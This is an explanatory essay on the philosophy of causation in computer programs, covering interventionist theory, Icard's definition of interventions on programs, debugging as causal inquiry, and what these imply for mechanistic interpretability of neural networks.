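# Causal explanation of computer programs: whether every deterministic computation counts as causal, and what follows for neural networks

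## Programs, interventions and the claims in dispute

A causal explanation of a computer program identifies the parts of the computation that produce its output. Programmers give such explanations when they debug, for example when they say that the total is wrong because the loop skipped the last row. Neural network researchers give them when they report that one group of units makes a network refuse a request. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the word "causal" adds in these cases. In an ordinary program, each step determines the next, and anyone with the code and the input can work out every value, so it is not obvious what a causal claim could add.

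Some people conclude that a causal explanation of a deterministic program adds nothing to reading its code. Interventionists, who follow the philosopher James Woodward, reply that a causal claim concerns what would happen if one part took a different value, and that someone who has read every line of a program can still get this wrong. Others hold that a program is a mathematical object, like a function or a proof, and that mathematical objects contain no causes. The dispute matters most in practice for the study of neural networks, because a network in use is also a deterministic program.

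### Deterministic programs and causal models

A computation is deterministic when the program and its input fix every later value. In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Icard describes a program as something that starts with values for a set of variables, changes them step by step and halts, with the final values as its output. He models programs that flip coins by adding a separate tape of random bits, which acts like another input. For any particular sequence of bits on the tape, the program runs deterministically.

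A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call each function a mechanism and its inputs the parents of the variable it computes. In an electronic circuit, the variables could be the wires and the mechanisms the gates. If no chain of parents loops back on itself, one can find all the values by starting with the variables that have no parents and working forward, which for a program amounts to running it. A line of code such as "total := price + tax" gives most of a causal model. The symbol := means "compute the right-hand side and store it under the name on the left", so total is a variable, price and tax are its parents, and the mechanism is addition.

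This definition does not mention probability. Causal models often include probabilities because scientists apply them to patients or economies, where many influences go unmeasured and look like noise. In *Causality and Semantic Separation*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) question the need for probability in explaining causality. They take d-separation, a standard test on causal diagrams for whether some variables block all influence between two others, and prove that it coincides with a condition on how values pass through deterministic functions. They model this condition on noninterference, a property from computer security. A program has this property if varying its secret inputs never changes its public outputs. Noninterference is thus already a claim about what would happen under a change, and it makes sense for a program with no randomness.

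### Observing a value and setting it

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by overriding whatever normally computes it, and lets the rest of the system run. In a causal model, this means replacing one mechanism with a constant and leaving the others unchanged. Philosophers call such a change surgical, meaning that any other change in the system results from the change to that variable.

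Setting a value differs from observing it, and the usual illustration is a barometer. Low atmospheric pressure makes the needle fall and also brings storms. Seeing the needle fall is therefore evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing it down with a finger is not, because the finger then sets the needle's position instead of the pressure. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the difference with a "do" operator. Writing Pr for probability, Pr(storm | needle low) is higher than Pr(storm), while Pr(storm | do(needle low)) equals Pr(storm).

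*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) defines a causal Bayesian network, the probabilistic relative of the models above, as a distribution for the undisturbed system together with a procedure for deriving another distribution for each intervention. The undisturbed distribution alone does not supply this procedure, so a record of observations does not fully specify the network.

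### Two programs that agree on every ordinary run

The same gap between observing and setting appears in programs three lines long. Program P reads a bit x, which is 0 or 1, and runs

- a := x
- b := x
- y := a

Program Q is the same except for its last line, which is y := b. Both programs output y. There are only two possible inputs, so one small table covers everything either program does without intervention.

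| Ordinary run | x | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P on input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q on input 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P on input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q on input 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every variable has the same value in P as in Q, so no one could tell from a log of all the variables over a million runs which program had produced it.

Suppose both programs run on input 1 and we intervene to set b to 0. In each, the first line stores 1 in a, and the intervention overrides the second line, which would have stored 1 in b. P then copies a and outputs 1, while Q copies b and outputs 0. If we set a to 0 instead, P outputs 0 and Q outputs 1.

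| Run on input 1 | x | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P with b set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q with b set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P with a set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q with a set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In P, b is like the barometer needle. Suppose x is set by a fair coin flip. If we observe that b is 0, y must also be 0, since b is 0 only when x is 0. But if an intervention sets b to 0, y is still 1 half of the time. In symbols, Pr(y = 1 | b = 0) is 0 and Pr(y = 1 | do(b = 0)) is 1/2. In Q, both probabilities are 0.

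Even when two variables are equal and using either gives the same output, it matters which one the program uses, because the code may later change. If a programmer edits the second line to b := 0, P still works but Q breaks.

The example does not depend on computers. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, a survey of this family of theories, has a version in linear equations, given here with Greek letters for the coefficients. Let U and V stand for outside influences, and let

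Y = αX + U
Z = βX + γY + V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = δX + W, where δ = β + αγ and W = γU + V. The equation for Y and this new equation for Z together have exactly the same solutions in X, Y and Z as the original pair, so both pairs imply the same correlations. But if an experimenter sets Y to some value y₀, the original pair gives Z = βX + γy₀ + V, which depends on y₀, while the new pair gives Z = δX + W whatever y₀ is.

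An economist who has only measurements of X, Y and Z has to intervene, or find some substitute for intervening, to learn which pair of equations is right, whereas a programmer can find out whether b matters to P by reading the program's last line. Much of the disagreement about programs comes from how people interpret this difference.

### Interventionism

Interventionism is the view that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. It builds on the old and fairly commonsensical idea that a cause is something one could in principle use to change the effect. Earlier versions tied this to human action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price held that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. This definition has trouble with causes that nobody can manipulate, such as the friction between continental plates that sets off an earthquake. It also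 fails to rule out spurious causes, because an experimenter could freely choose to set a barometer according to the air pressure, and its reading would then still correlate with storms. Pearl and Woodward instead define an intervention by how the change connects to the rest of the system, regardless of who or what makes it.

According to Woodward, a causal explanation of an outcome should answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" Take P on input 1, with output 1. If x or a had been 0, the output would have been 0, but if b had been 0, the output would still have been 1. Someone who can answer all three questions understands why P gave the output it did. With only the table of ordinary runs, they could answer the question about x but would have to guess about a and b.

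A difference-maker is a variable whose change, under intervention, changes the outcome to be explained. The variable b is a difference-maker for y in Q but not in P. The encyclopedia entry expresses the size of the difference as a subtraction. For b on input 1, this is the value of y with b set to 1 minus the value of y with b set to 0, which is 1 − 1 = 0 in P and 1 − 0 = 1 in Q. The difference can depend on the values of the other variables. If the last line were "y := 1 if a and b are both 1, otherwise 0", changing b would change y when a is 1 but not when a is 0. This is why the definition requires only that *some* intervention changes Y.

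One objection to interventionism is that it is circular, since intervening on a variable already means causing it to change. Interventionists generally accept that they have not reduced causation to anything more basic. They reply that testing whether b affects y requires some causal knowledge, chiefly that overriding b affects y only through b, but not prior knowledge of whether b affects y. Woodward states formal conditions on interventions to make this precise.

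The interventionist account does rule things out, contrary to the other complaint, that it is too permissive to do so. The encyclopedia entry shows this by comparing it with a rival account that contradicts it. Some philosophers hold that one event causes another only if a continuous physical process connects them and carries energy or some other conserved quantity. On that account, a gardener's failure to water a plant did not cause its death, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant. On the interventionist account it did, because the plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it.

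### The three positions

According to the triviality claim, every correct account of a deterministic computation is causal, so calling it causal adds nothing. A full account of P consists of its lines, and each line gives the way one value comes from earlier ones, which is all that a mechanism is. From the lines anyone can derive every ordinary run and the result of every override as well. No further causal fact is left over for an experiment to find. P and Q need not embarrass someone who holds this view. The two programs have different last lines, and a table of values that fails to separate them was never a full account of either. Researchers who do not hold the view have granted its starting point. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write that in an obvious sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model", and a blog post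 from the Stanford AI Lab describes such models as closed, deterministic systems whose causal relationships are all known. Neither goes on to call the word empty; both argue that what people lack is a higher-level causal account that they can understand. (Philosophers also use "triviality" for a separate problem, that under loose matching rules every system counts as running every algorithm. The name for that problem here is implementation triviality.)

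Interventionists agree that the code of P settles what every override would do, but hold that causal claims about programs still have content. "The variable b causes y" is true of Q and false of P, so people can be wrong about such claims. Not every true statement about a program is causal. "b and y are always equal" is true of P, but it doesn't give a causal direction or imply what happens when b changes. Geiger, Harding and Icard take this side. They treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation that identifies difference-makers, answers what-if questions and allows control, at least in principle. They acknowledge that some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, deny that computational explanation is causal.

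On the third view, programs contain no causes. Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that a trained model is an abstract object, a mathematical function together with a specification for computing it, and that strictly speaking nothing in it causes anything. The causes are in the physical machine that runs the program, where charges move on a chip and one state of memory brings about the next. Buijsman still allows what-if questions about the model, since its output depends on its input and parameters in the sense that the output could have been different if they had been. Much of Woodward's apparatus carries over to that dependence. On this view, y in the example depends on b in Q but not in P, and "causes" is the wrong word for the relation.

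### Why the dispute reaches neural networks

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, applies a fixed function to it, and passes on a new list. The numbers inside are the network's activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽ˡ⁾ is the list of activations at layer l and a⁽⁰⁾ is the input. Training sets the functions; at inference, when people use the finished network, they stay as they are. A language model produces a probability distribution over the possible next words or word-pieces, and a separate step then draws one of them at random. Fix those draws, as with Icard's tape of random bits, and the whole process is a deterministic program in the same sense as P and Q. (Parallel hardware can add tiny rounding differences from run to run, which one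 has to hold fixed too.)

Every operation in a neural network is on record, but nobody can look at billions of multiplications and see which activations produce the output, like a in P, and which only match it, like b. Researchers often begin with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a probe on one layer accurately predicts whether a model will refuse a request. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from the layer, but it doesn't show that the layer produces the refusal, just as the perfect match between b and y in P doesn't show that b produces y. To show that it does, a researcher has to replace the layer's activations, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the refusals change. Joshi and colleagues point to cases in which a probe is highly accurate, yet pushing the activations along the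 same direction does not reliably change what the model does.

Some definitions of mechanistic interpretability, the usual name for research that tries to reverse-engineer networks, require causal explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found four uses of the label. The strictest covers only work that discovers causal mechanisms between input and output, and excludes studies that only correlate activations with inputs or outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also makes causal-mechanistic explanation part of its definition of the field. If the triviality claim is right, every correct account of a network meets this requirement, but if Buijsman is right, no account of a network as software could strictly meet it.

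## How to intervene on a program

An intervention on a causal model replaces one variable's mechanism with a constant. Programs make this harder because a variable may be assigned a value on several lines, or thousands of times in a loop, so an intervention has to specify which assignments to override. Icard overrides all of them. He defines an intervention as an operation that turns a program's code into the code of a new program, which holds the chosen variables at the chosen values throughout the run.

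Icard defines an intervention on a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The tape stores variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, each a whole number, with only finitely many of them different from 0. The intervention adds instructions at the beginning of the machine's program that write the chosen values onto the tape. Then, before every original instruction, it adds a check on whether the machine is at a part of the tape that belongs to a chosen variable. If it is, the machine carries out the instruction but leaves the tape unchanged. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) gives a shorter version, in which the intervention sets the variables, then runs the program and ignores any write to them.

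The new program is as ordinary as the old one. To find out what would have happened under the intervention, one runs it.

### Alf, Bea and Cam

Icard's example is a small story. If Alf were in trouble, his neighbours Bea and Cam would each like to help, unless the other is already helping. On hearing of the trouble, each looks once to see whether the other is on the way. If not, each starts to prepare, then goes, and never looks again. Five variables, each 0 or 1, describe the situation: A (Alf is in trouble), D (Bea intends to help), E (Cam intends to help), B (Bea goes) and C (Cam goes). All of them start at 0, and the program is

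1. if A = 1 and C = 0 then D := 1
2. if A = 1 and B = 0 then E := 1
3. B := D
4. C := E

The table gives the final values under no intervention and under two interventions.

| Intervention | A | D | E | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold A at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold A at 1 and B at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When A is 1, both neighbours look before either has set off, so both go. When B is also 1, Cam sees that Bea is already going and stays at home, and E stays at 0.

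To draw a causal graph of the program, Icard adapts a definition from Woodward. X is a direct cause of Y if there are two interventions that hold every variable except Y fixed, differ only in the value they give X, and lead to different final values of Y. For example, A is a direct cause of D because, with B, C and E held at 0, D ends at 1 if A is 1 and at 0 if A is 0. A is not a direct cause of B, because when D is held fixed, line 3 copies the same value into B whatever A is. Checking every pair in this way gives six arrows.

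```
D ──────→ B
↑ ↖       │
│    A    │
│      ↘  ↓
C ←────── E
```

The graph contains a cycle, from B to E to C to D and back to B, which causal Bayesian networks do not allow. Line 3 writes B only after line 2 has used it, but an intervention holds B fixed from the start of the run, so line 2 reads the value set by the intervention. This is why the graph has an arrow from B to E. No single run goes round the cycle. "B" names a place in memory whose contents change during the run.

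Holding every other variable fixed also matters when one variable affects another by two routes that cancel out. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, discusses a standard medical example, in which birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly and lower it by preventing pregnancies, which themselves raise the risk. If the two effects balanced exactly, women who took the pill would have no more thromboses than women who did not. A program can do this too:

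- a := x
- b := x
- y := a − b

Here y is 0 whatever x is, so intervening on x alone never changes y. But if an intervention holds b fixed, changing a changes y. Icard's graph has arrows from x to a and b, and from a and b to y. Woodward calls a variable like x a contributing cause of y rather than a total cause.

### Which graphs a program can have

You can draw the graph of a four-line program by hand, but Icard proves that no method does this for every program. Direct causation is only semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure always stops with "yes" when X is a direct cause of Y but may run forever when it is not.

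The procedure searches through all pairs of interventions that could establish the arrow. Some of the resulting programs never halt, so the search can't wait for one pair to finish before starting the next. It runs the first pair for a few steps, then the first two pairs for a few more, then the first three, and so on. If two interventions with different results exist, the search eventually finds them.

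No procedure can also always answer "no" correctly. For any program T, we can build a second program that runs T on the value of X₁ and writes the result to X₂. X₁ is a direct cause of X₂ exactly when T gives different results for at least two inputs. A procedure that answered every question about direct causes correctly would therefore determine whether an arbitrary program computes a constant function, which no procedure can do.

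Icard also proves that every computably enumerable graph is the causal graph of some program. A graph is computably enumerable if some program can list all its arrows one by one, perhaps without ever finishing. The program he builds for a given graph looks for the first two variables that are not 0, Xᵢ and Xⱼ, with i < j. If Xᵢ is 1, the program goes through the list of arrows until it finds one from Xⱼ to Xᵢ, copies Xⱼ into Xᵢ and halts. If Xᵢ is greater than 1, it looks for an arrow from Xᵢ to Xⱼ instead, copies Xᵢ into Xⱼ and halts. If the arrow it is looking for isn't on the list, it searches forever.

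Suppose the list has an arrow from Xₙ to Xₘ. We start Xₘ at 1, set every other variable to 0, and compare setting Xₙ to 2 with setting it to 3. The program copies Xₙ into Xₘ, which ends at 2 in one case and 3 in the other, so Xₙ is a direct cause of Xₘ. If the list has no such arrow, no pair of interventions gives different results.

So a program can have almost any causal structure. The first result also shows that although a program's code determines all the causal facts about it, no general method can work them out from the code. This matters less for neural networks, because the proof relies on programs with unlimited memory that might never halt. A network processes an input in a fixed number of steps on numbers of limited precision, so one could in principle try every pair of interventions, though there are far too many to try in practice.

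### Why a law of equation-based models fails

The last two rows of the Alf table break a law that Pearl calls composition, which holds in causal models made of equations. Under this law, if setting A to 1 would make both B and C equal to 1, then setting both A and B to 1 would also make C equal to 1.

In an equation-based model, the result of an intervention is the solution of the equations that remain. Suppose that setting A to 1 gives B = 1 and C = 1. If we also replace the equation for B with B = 1, the old solution still satisfies every equation because B was already 1, so C is still 1. In Icard's program, however, holding A at 1 gives B = 1 and C = 1, while holding both A and B at 1 gives C = 0.

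Equations describe a state, whereas programs carry out steps. If we read the four lines of the Alf program as equations and set A to 1, they require B to be 1 exactly when C is 0. That has two solutions, one in which only Bea goes and one in which only Cam goes, and the program produces neither. A simpler example is x := x + 1, which is a valid line of code, although the equation x = x + 1 has no solution.

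An obvious reply is that the program has been described badly. We can write B₀ for the value of B before line 3 and B₁ for its value afterwards, and label C the same way. Line 2 reads B₀, so holding A and B₁ at 1 leaves C₁ at 1. This restores composition and removes the cycle from the graph. Ibeling and Icard accept this, but they think it too strict to require time labels in every case, because we often don't know the order in which a program does things. Their example is an image generator that draws clouds and blue skies when asked for a cityscape, but may leave out the clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

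They also work out which laws hold for every program under Icard's definition, and there are very few. If an intervention holds A at 1, then A ends at 1. Anything that follows logically from the results of an intervention is also true after it. For deterministic programs, an intervention has at most one outcome, and for programs that always halt it has at least one. None of these laws connects the result of one intervention with the result of another, so without further information about a program, we can't infer what happens when A and B are both held at 1 from what happens when only A is.

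### Intervening at one point in a run

Programmers often don't want to hold a variable fixed for the whole run. In *Demystifying Dependence*, Koppel and Jackson (2020) object that Icard's definition gives no way to change a variable only in the fifth pass through a loop. They want a formal account of what programmers mean by saying that one piece of software depends on another. They base it on causation because dependence concerns what would happen if a different, closely related program ran.

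One account treats a run as a series of states. Each state consists of the values of the variables and the position in the code, and the program determines the next state. Each step also has a set of permitted alternatives. In the account's simple example language, an assignment may give its variable a different value and a branch may go the other way, but nothing else may change. An intervention replaces one step in one run with a permitted alternative, after which the program carries on as usual. In the program `x := x + 1; y := x + 1`, starting with x = 1, the first step is a cause of x being 2 at the end, because replacing it with `x := 3` leaves x at 3. The second step is not a cause of this, because no permitted change to it affects x.

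One has to say which step to replace, but an intervention can change how many times a loop runs or whether a function runs at all. "The fifth pass through the loop" may then refer to something different in the changed run, or to nothing. Koppel and Jackson call this an unsolved problem.

An intervention can change which variables exist. In Icard's example, students arrive for an exam, most of them without a pencil. The program first sets the number of students, then creates a variable for each student recording whether they brought a pencil. A student is prepared if they brought one or if there are enough spare pencils for everyone who needs one. Suppose everyone is prepared. Would they still be if there had been five more students? To answer this, Icard sets the number of students to its old value plus five, which creates variables for the extra students. The answer is yes if some arrangement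 guarantees as many pencils as students, and probably no if there just happened to be enough.

### Woodward's conditions and the debugger

Programmers normally intervene with a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program, shows its variables and lets the user change them before the program resumes. Whether this counts as an intervention in the philosophical sense depends on the conditions that Woodward set out in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Let I be the act of overriding X, and let Y be the outcome. The conditions are

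1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch, so that when it is on, X depends only on I and no longer on its usual causes.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that affects Y by a path that avoids X.

The debugger usually satisfies the first condition, and the user can check by reading the variable back. The condition fails if the compiled program uses a copy of the value that the debugger did not change.

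Changing a variable X while the program runs works only until the program next writes to X. If the user changes X just before a loop that recomputes it, the loop overwrites the new value. Icard avoids this by ignoring later writes. Koppel and Jackson avoid it by choosing a narrower variable, the value of X at one point in one run, which the program computes only once.

The third condition can fail in ways that are hard to notice. Two variable names may refer to the same place in memory, so that changing one changes the other. If the second variable also affects Y, the experiment no longer shows what X does on its own. Pausing the program can also affect the result if the program reads a clock or waits for a reply from another machine.

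The fourth condition causes the most trouble outside computing. Papineau gives the example of a parent who chooses an expensive school. Wealthier parents are more likely to choose one, and wealth also helps children's exam results in other ways, so the choice is not an intervention even though it is deliberate. A programmer would make the same mistake by overriding X only on large inputs, if large inputs also make the program crash for other reasons. Determinism makes this mistake easy to avoid, because the programmer can run the program twice on the same input, once with the override and once without. Everything the override doesn't affect is then identical in the two runs, so any difference in Y must come from the override. Medical researchers can't give the same patient both the drug and no drug under the same circumstances, so they use randomised trials to approximate this comparison.

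An intervention can meet all four conditions and still be useless. Koppel and Jackson describe a project that collected statistics from users' computers about what was true of a program's state when it crashed. The facts most strongly correlated with crashes were often just signs of a large input. Suppose crashes are correlated with strings longer than 1,000 characters, and we want to know whether the length is the cause. To intervene, we would have to choose a particular long string, and the result depends on which one we choose. If the program stores each string's length in a separate field, we can change that field instead, but the program will then probably crash regardless of the original bug, because the field no longer matches the string.

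By Woodward's conditions, changing the field is an intervention on the field but not on the length of the string, because the change causes the crash through the mismatch and leaves the string's length the same. Koppel and Jackson conclude that a claim about dependence must also specify which changes are allowed, and that the program's code generally does not contain this specification. For example, one module may count as depending on another only if we allow the second module to crash the whole program. A software engineer may rule that out, while a security engineer worried about an attacker may not. The code does determine the result of each change, and people only choose which changes to ask about. But "y depends on b" is a claim about some range of changes, so it has no definite truth value until someone has specified the range.

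### Debugging as causal inquiry

Zeller (2002), in *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, used a debugger to search for causes automatically. His main case was a version of GCC, a widely used compiler, which crashed on a short C program. Deleting parts of the C program and recompiling it showed, after 21 tests, that GCC crashed when the characters "+ 1.0" were present and worked without them.

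This doesn't show how to repair the compiler, so Zeller next looked inside it. His tool ran GCC on both versions of the short program, paused both runs at the same point and compared everything in memory. It then copied some of the differing values from the failing run into the working run, let that run continue, and checked whether it crashed. By trying different subsets, it narrowed the differences down to those that made the run crash. Neural network researchers do something similar when they replace an activation with its value on another input.

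In the middle of the run there were 871 differences. The tool first copied about half of them, which made GCC stop with an error message about its inconsistent state. The tool counted such results as neither a pass nor the original failure, and moved on to smaller groups. After 44 tests, one difference was left, a node for an addition in the tree that GCC uses to represent the program it is compiling. Just before the crash there were 1,224 differences, and 15 tests reduced them to a single pointer, which made part of the tree contain itself. A function that walked through the tree then kept going until GCC crashed.

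The tool found a chain of causes, from the text "+ 1.0" to the extra node to the loop in the tree to the crash, and tested each link by intervention, without analysing GCC's code. In principle, someone could have worked out the same chain by reading the code, which was available the whole time, but the person looking for the bug did not know it until the experiments were done.

Zeller's experiments can't establish which link in the causal chain is the error, because that depends on what the compiler's authors intended. Removing "+ 1.0", avoiding the addition node and breaking the loop would each prevent the crash, and none is more correct than the others as a cause. In this case, the intermediate states looked fine up to a step that rewrites (a + b) × c as a × c + b × c. That step used one stored copy of c in both places when it needed two, and the repair was to make a second copy. The method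 also needs a second run that works, and it can only identify causes that differ between the two runs.

The method also gives different answers from program slicing, an older technique that collects every statement that could influence a given variable. For the line "if p then z := x * y", the slice for z includes p, x and y. But if x and z are both 0 before the line runs, changing p or y alone leaves z at 0, so neither is a difference-maker. Changing x does alter z, provided that p is true and y is not 0. *Causal Program Dependence Analysis* (2021) measures how strongly one statement depends on another, not only whether it does. It uses Pearl's do operator to set one statement to 1 and to 0, compares the effects on the other, and draws a graph with the strength of each dependence as the weight of an arrow.

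Sometimes changing one thing is not enough. Suppose that an app charges a customer through one payment service and switches to a second if the first fails. The first service succeeds. If it had failed, the second would have taken over and the payment would still have gone through, so the success of the first service seems to make no difference. Yet it is what processed the payment. Koppel and Jackson deal with such cases by allowing additional interventions elsewhere in the run, here one that makes the second service fail too. This has an awkward consequence, which they show with the following program:

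1. a := 1
2. b := 1
3. if a = 1 then x := a, otherwise x := b

At the end x is 1. Changing line 1 to a := 2 sends the program down the other branch, where x receives the value of b, which is also 1. If a second intervention keeps the program on the first branch, x becomes 2, so line 1 counts as a cause of x being 1. By the same reasoning, line 2 is also a cause, because changing it to b := 2 and forcing the program onto the other branch makes x 2, even though the actual run never used b to compute x. Koppel and Jackson report that they disagree with each other about whether this is acceptable. Both know exactly what the program does, but they disagree about which combinations of interventions should count.

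### Does a causal model need noise?

One objection to applying causal models to deterministic programs is that structural causal models, the kind used here, require exogenous noise, meaning random influences from outside the model. The blog post *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* raises this objection for neural networks in a footnote, arguing that because their computations are deterministic, they have no well-formed causal model unless the theory is extended.

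A deterministic program fits the definition of a structural causal model if its input is the exogenous variable. Koppel and Jackson describe structural causal models as deterministic programs with non-deterministic inputs. The exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, possibly with probabilities attached, and fixed functions determine all the other variables. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) models neural networks in this way. The input varies because a researcher draws it from a collection of examples, but the chosen input and intervention together determine every activation.

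Questions about what would have happened in a particular case rely on determinism. Icard illustrates this with a race between a tortoise, which starts at position 1 and moves forward by 1 at every step, and a hare, which starts at 0. At each step the hare has a 1 in 4 chance of jumping forward by a random distance between 1 and 7. Suppose that in one race it jumps 1 at the first step, rests at the second and jumps 3 at the third, which takes it to position 4, level with the tortoise. To find out whether it would still have caught up by then without the first jump, we keep the other random choices as they were, set the hare's position after the first step to 0 and run the race again. The hare reaches 3 while the tortoise is at 4, so it would not have caught up. If we drew the later jumps afresh, we would get only a probability that it caught up. In a program without random choices, we need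 to know only the input to answer such questions.

There is a deeper version of the objection, though, because noise can do more than supply variation. For Papineau, it is part of what makes a relation causal. He holds that X causes Y if and only if X comes before Y in a system of deterministic laws in which each variable also has its own outside influence, and these influences are statistically independent of one another. The independence gives the system a direction. In his example, weight W and anxiety N both raise blood pressure H. With all coefficients set to 1 for simplicity,

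W = e₁, N = e₂, H = W + N + e₃

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the independent outside influences. One can rearrange these equations so that H comes first and W and N depend on it:

H = e₁ + e₂ + e₃, W = H − (e₂ + e₃), N = H − (e₁ + e₃)

Both sets of equations allow the same values. But in the second set all three outside terms contain e₃, so they are no longer independent. According to Papineau, only the first set therefore gives the causal order.

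In the two-line program a := x, y := a, only x has an outside influence, e. The program's own order gives the equations x = e, a = x, y = a, and the reverse order gives y = e, a = y, x = a. Each set has only one outside term, so there is nothing for it to be correlated with. Independence therefore can't tell us whether x causes y or y causes x. The same happens in a neural network wherever a layer's function can be inverted, because the later activations then also determine the earlier ones.

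Treating the input as the exogenous variable doesn't solve this problem, because the input varies the network as a whole, not each activation separately. It helps only when different variables have their own inputs. If total := price + tax, and price and tax vary independently, their independence shows that they determine the total, for the same reason as with weight and anxiety.

An interventionist doesn't have this difficulty. Overriding a changes y, but overriding y doesn't change a, so a causes y. Papineau raises a version of the circularity objection, that talk of interventions is only a technical way of describing causal relations that must already exist for some other reason. For a program, the interventionist can at least explain where the direction of causation comes from. Each line computes the variable on its left from those on its right, and intervening on a variable overrides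 the line that computes it and leaves the other lines alone.

Papineau's account can also recover the causal direction if we consider the computer that runs the program. He argues that adding variables to the system rules out some misleading orderings because they no longer fit. Memory cells occasionally flip by accident, and faults in different cells are more or less independent. A fault in the cell that holds a, if it occurs before the program copies a, also changes y, but a fault in the cell that holds y does not change a. When we include these faults, every variable has its own outside influence, and only the order from x to a to y keeps those influences independent. This noise comes from the hardware and does not appear in the program's text.

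## The argument that every deterministic computation is causal

The case for the triviality claim is easiest to judge when each step stands on its own.

1. In a deterministic program, a fixed function computes each value from the input or from other values.
2. A set of variables with a function for each is a causal model.
3. So every correct description of the program describes a causal model, and is therefore causal.
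4. So calling a description of the program "causal" adds nothing to calling it correct.

Many writers accept steps 1 and 2. In *No fuss about causality*, a blogger calls every program in an imperative language (one whose instructions run in order) "an intricate causal model" and sees no room for doubt about causes once the program is available. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the same idea as the standard framing for neural networks, in which the layers supply the functions and the computation graph is the causal graph.

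None of these writers takes step 4. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues come close when they grant that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, though they also say that "not just any causal explanation will be apt". By granting this, they concede quite a lot to the triviality claim. If the full list of multiplications is already a causal explanation, then a better explanation is better because it is more intelligible, since both are causal.

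The argument also treats three different claims as one: that every program has a causal model, that every true statement about a program is causal, and that the word "causal" adds nothing for someone who knows the code.

### A causal model for every program

An interventionist can accept that every program has a causal model. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that anyone who gives a computational explanation commits, at least implicitly, to a causal reading of the computation. This requires only a way of dividing the computation into variables and a suitable notion of intervention on them. They make an exception for recursive functions, a formalism that defines functions by rules such as 0! = 1 and n! = n × (n − 1)!, because they regard it as a mathematical way of capturing which functions are computable, not as a computational model. This exception makes the general claim easier to defend but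 less informative, because a formalism that resists the causal reading is not counted as a computational model.

The program about Alf and his neighbours breaks one of the laws of equation-based causal models, so those models need a further restriction. *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning* (Ibeling and Icard, 2019) shows that programs and systems of computable equations match under suitable restrictions, with the equations as a declarative version of the program.

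Having a causal model is a very weak property, though. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any black box h that turns an input U into an output has a "trivial causal model" with one hidden variable, v₁ := h(U). The programs P and Q from the opening section both output a copy of x, so they share the trivial model v₁ := x, which doesn't show that Q uses b and P doesn't. One can split h into more variables with simpler functions, down to the full list of elementary operations.

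Between its inputs and its output, a single computation has many causal models, and they can disagree about what causes what. Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example with four input bits, A₁ to A₄. In one model, B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ are equal and 0 if not, B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄, and the output C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. In another model, D₁ is defined the same way as B₁, but D₂ is computed from all four input bits and already holds the correct output, which C copies.

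We can translate every state of one model into a state of the other. B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal. When all four inputs are 0, every other variable is 1. Setting B₁ to 0 then changes C to 0, but setting D₁ to 0 leaves C at 1. In terms of the B model, changing D₁ alone flips both B₁ and B₂, so they remain equal. B₁ and D₁ therefore have the same value on every ordinary run, but B₁ causes the output and D₁ does not.

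The claim "the comparison of A₁ with A₂ causes the output" is therefore neither true nor false until someone specifies the variables. A person who knows the circuit completely must still choose variables before making a causal claim, but this does not show that the circuit leaves any fact open, because both models follow from it. The choice also affects whether the claim is useful. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) accepts that a neural network induces a deterministic causal model, but argues that statements about dependence help people interpret the network only when the variables themselves have some interpretation.

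### True statements that are not causal

The argument fails at step 3, which moves from the program to every true statement about it. For example, "b always equals y" is true of both P and Q, although b causes y only in Q.

According to *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (2026), people who reason about computation usually ask whether a function is computable, how long it takes or what resources it needs, and typically have no formal framework for asking why a computation led to a specific outcome. For example, it may be important to know that a program sorts n numbers in at most n² steps, but we can't infer from this bound how the result would differ if one comparison had gone the other way.

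Step 3 would hold if "causal" were defined broadly enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines a causal query as any well-specified quantity about a network and its input distribution. Taken literally, this includes how often b equals y. But the examples given with the definition are about effects, such as what the network would output if we forced one activation to a given value. Anyone who used "causal" in the literal sense would need another word for the difference between P and Q.

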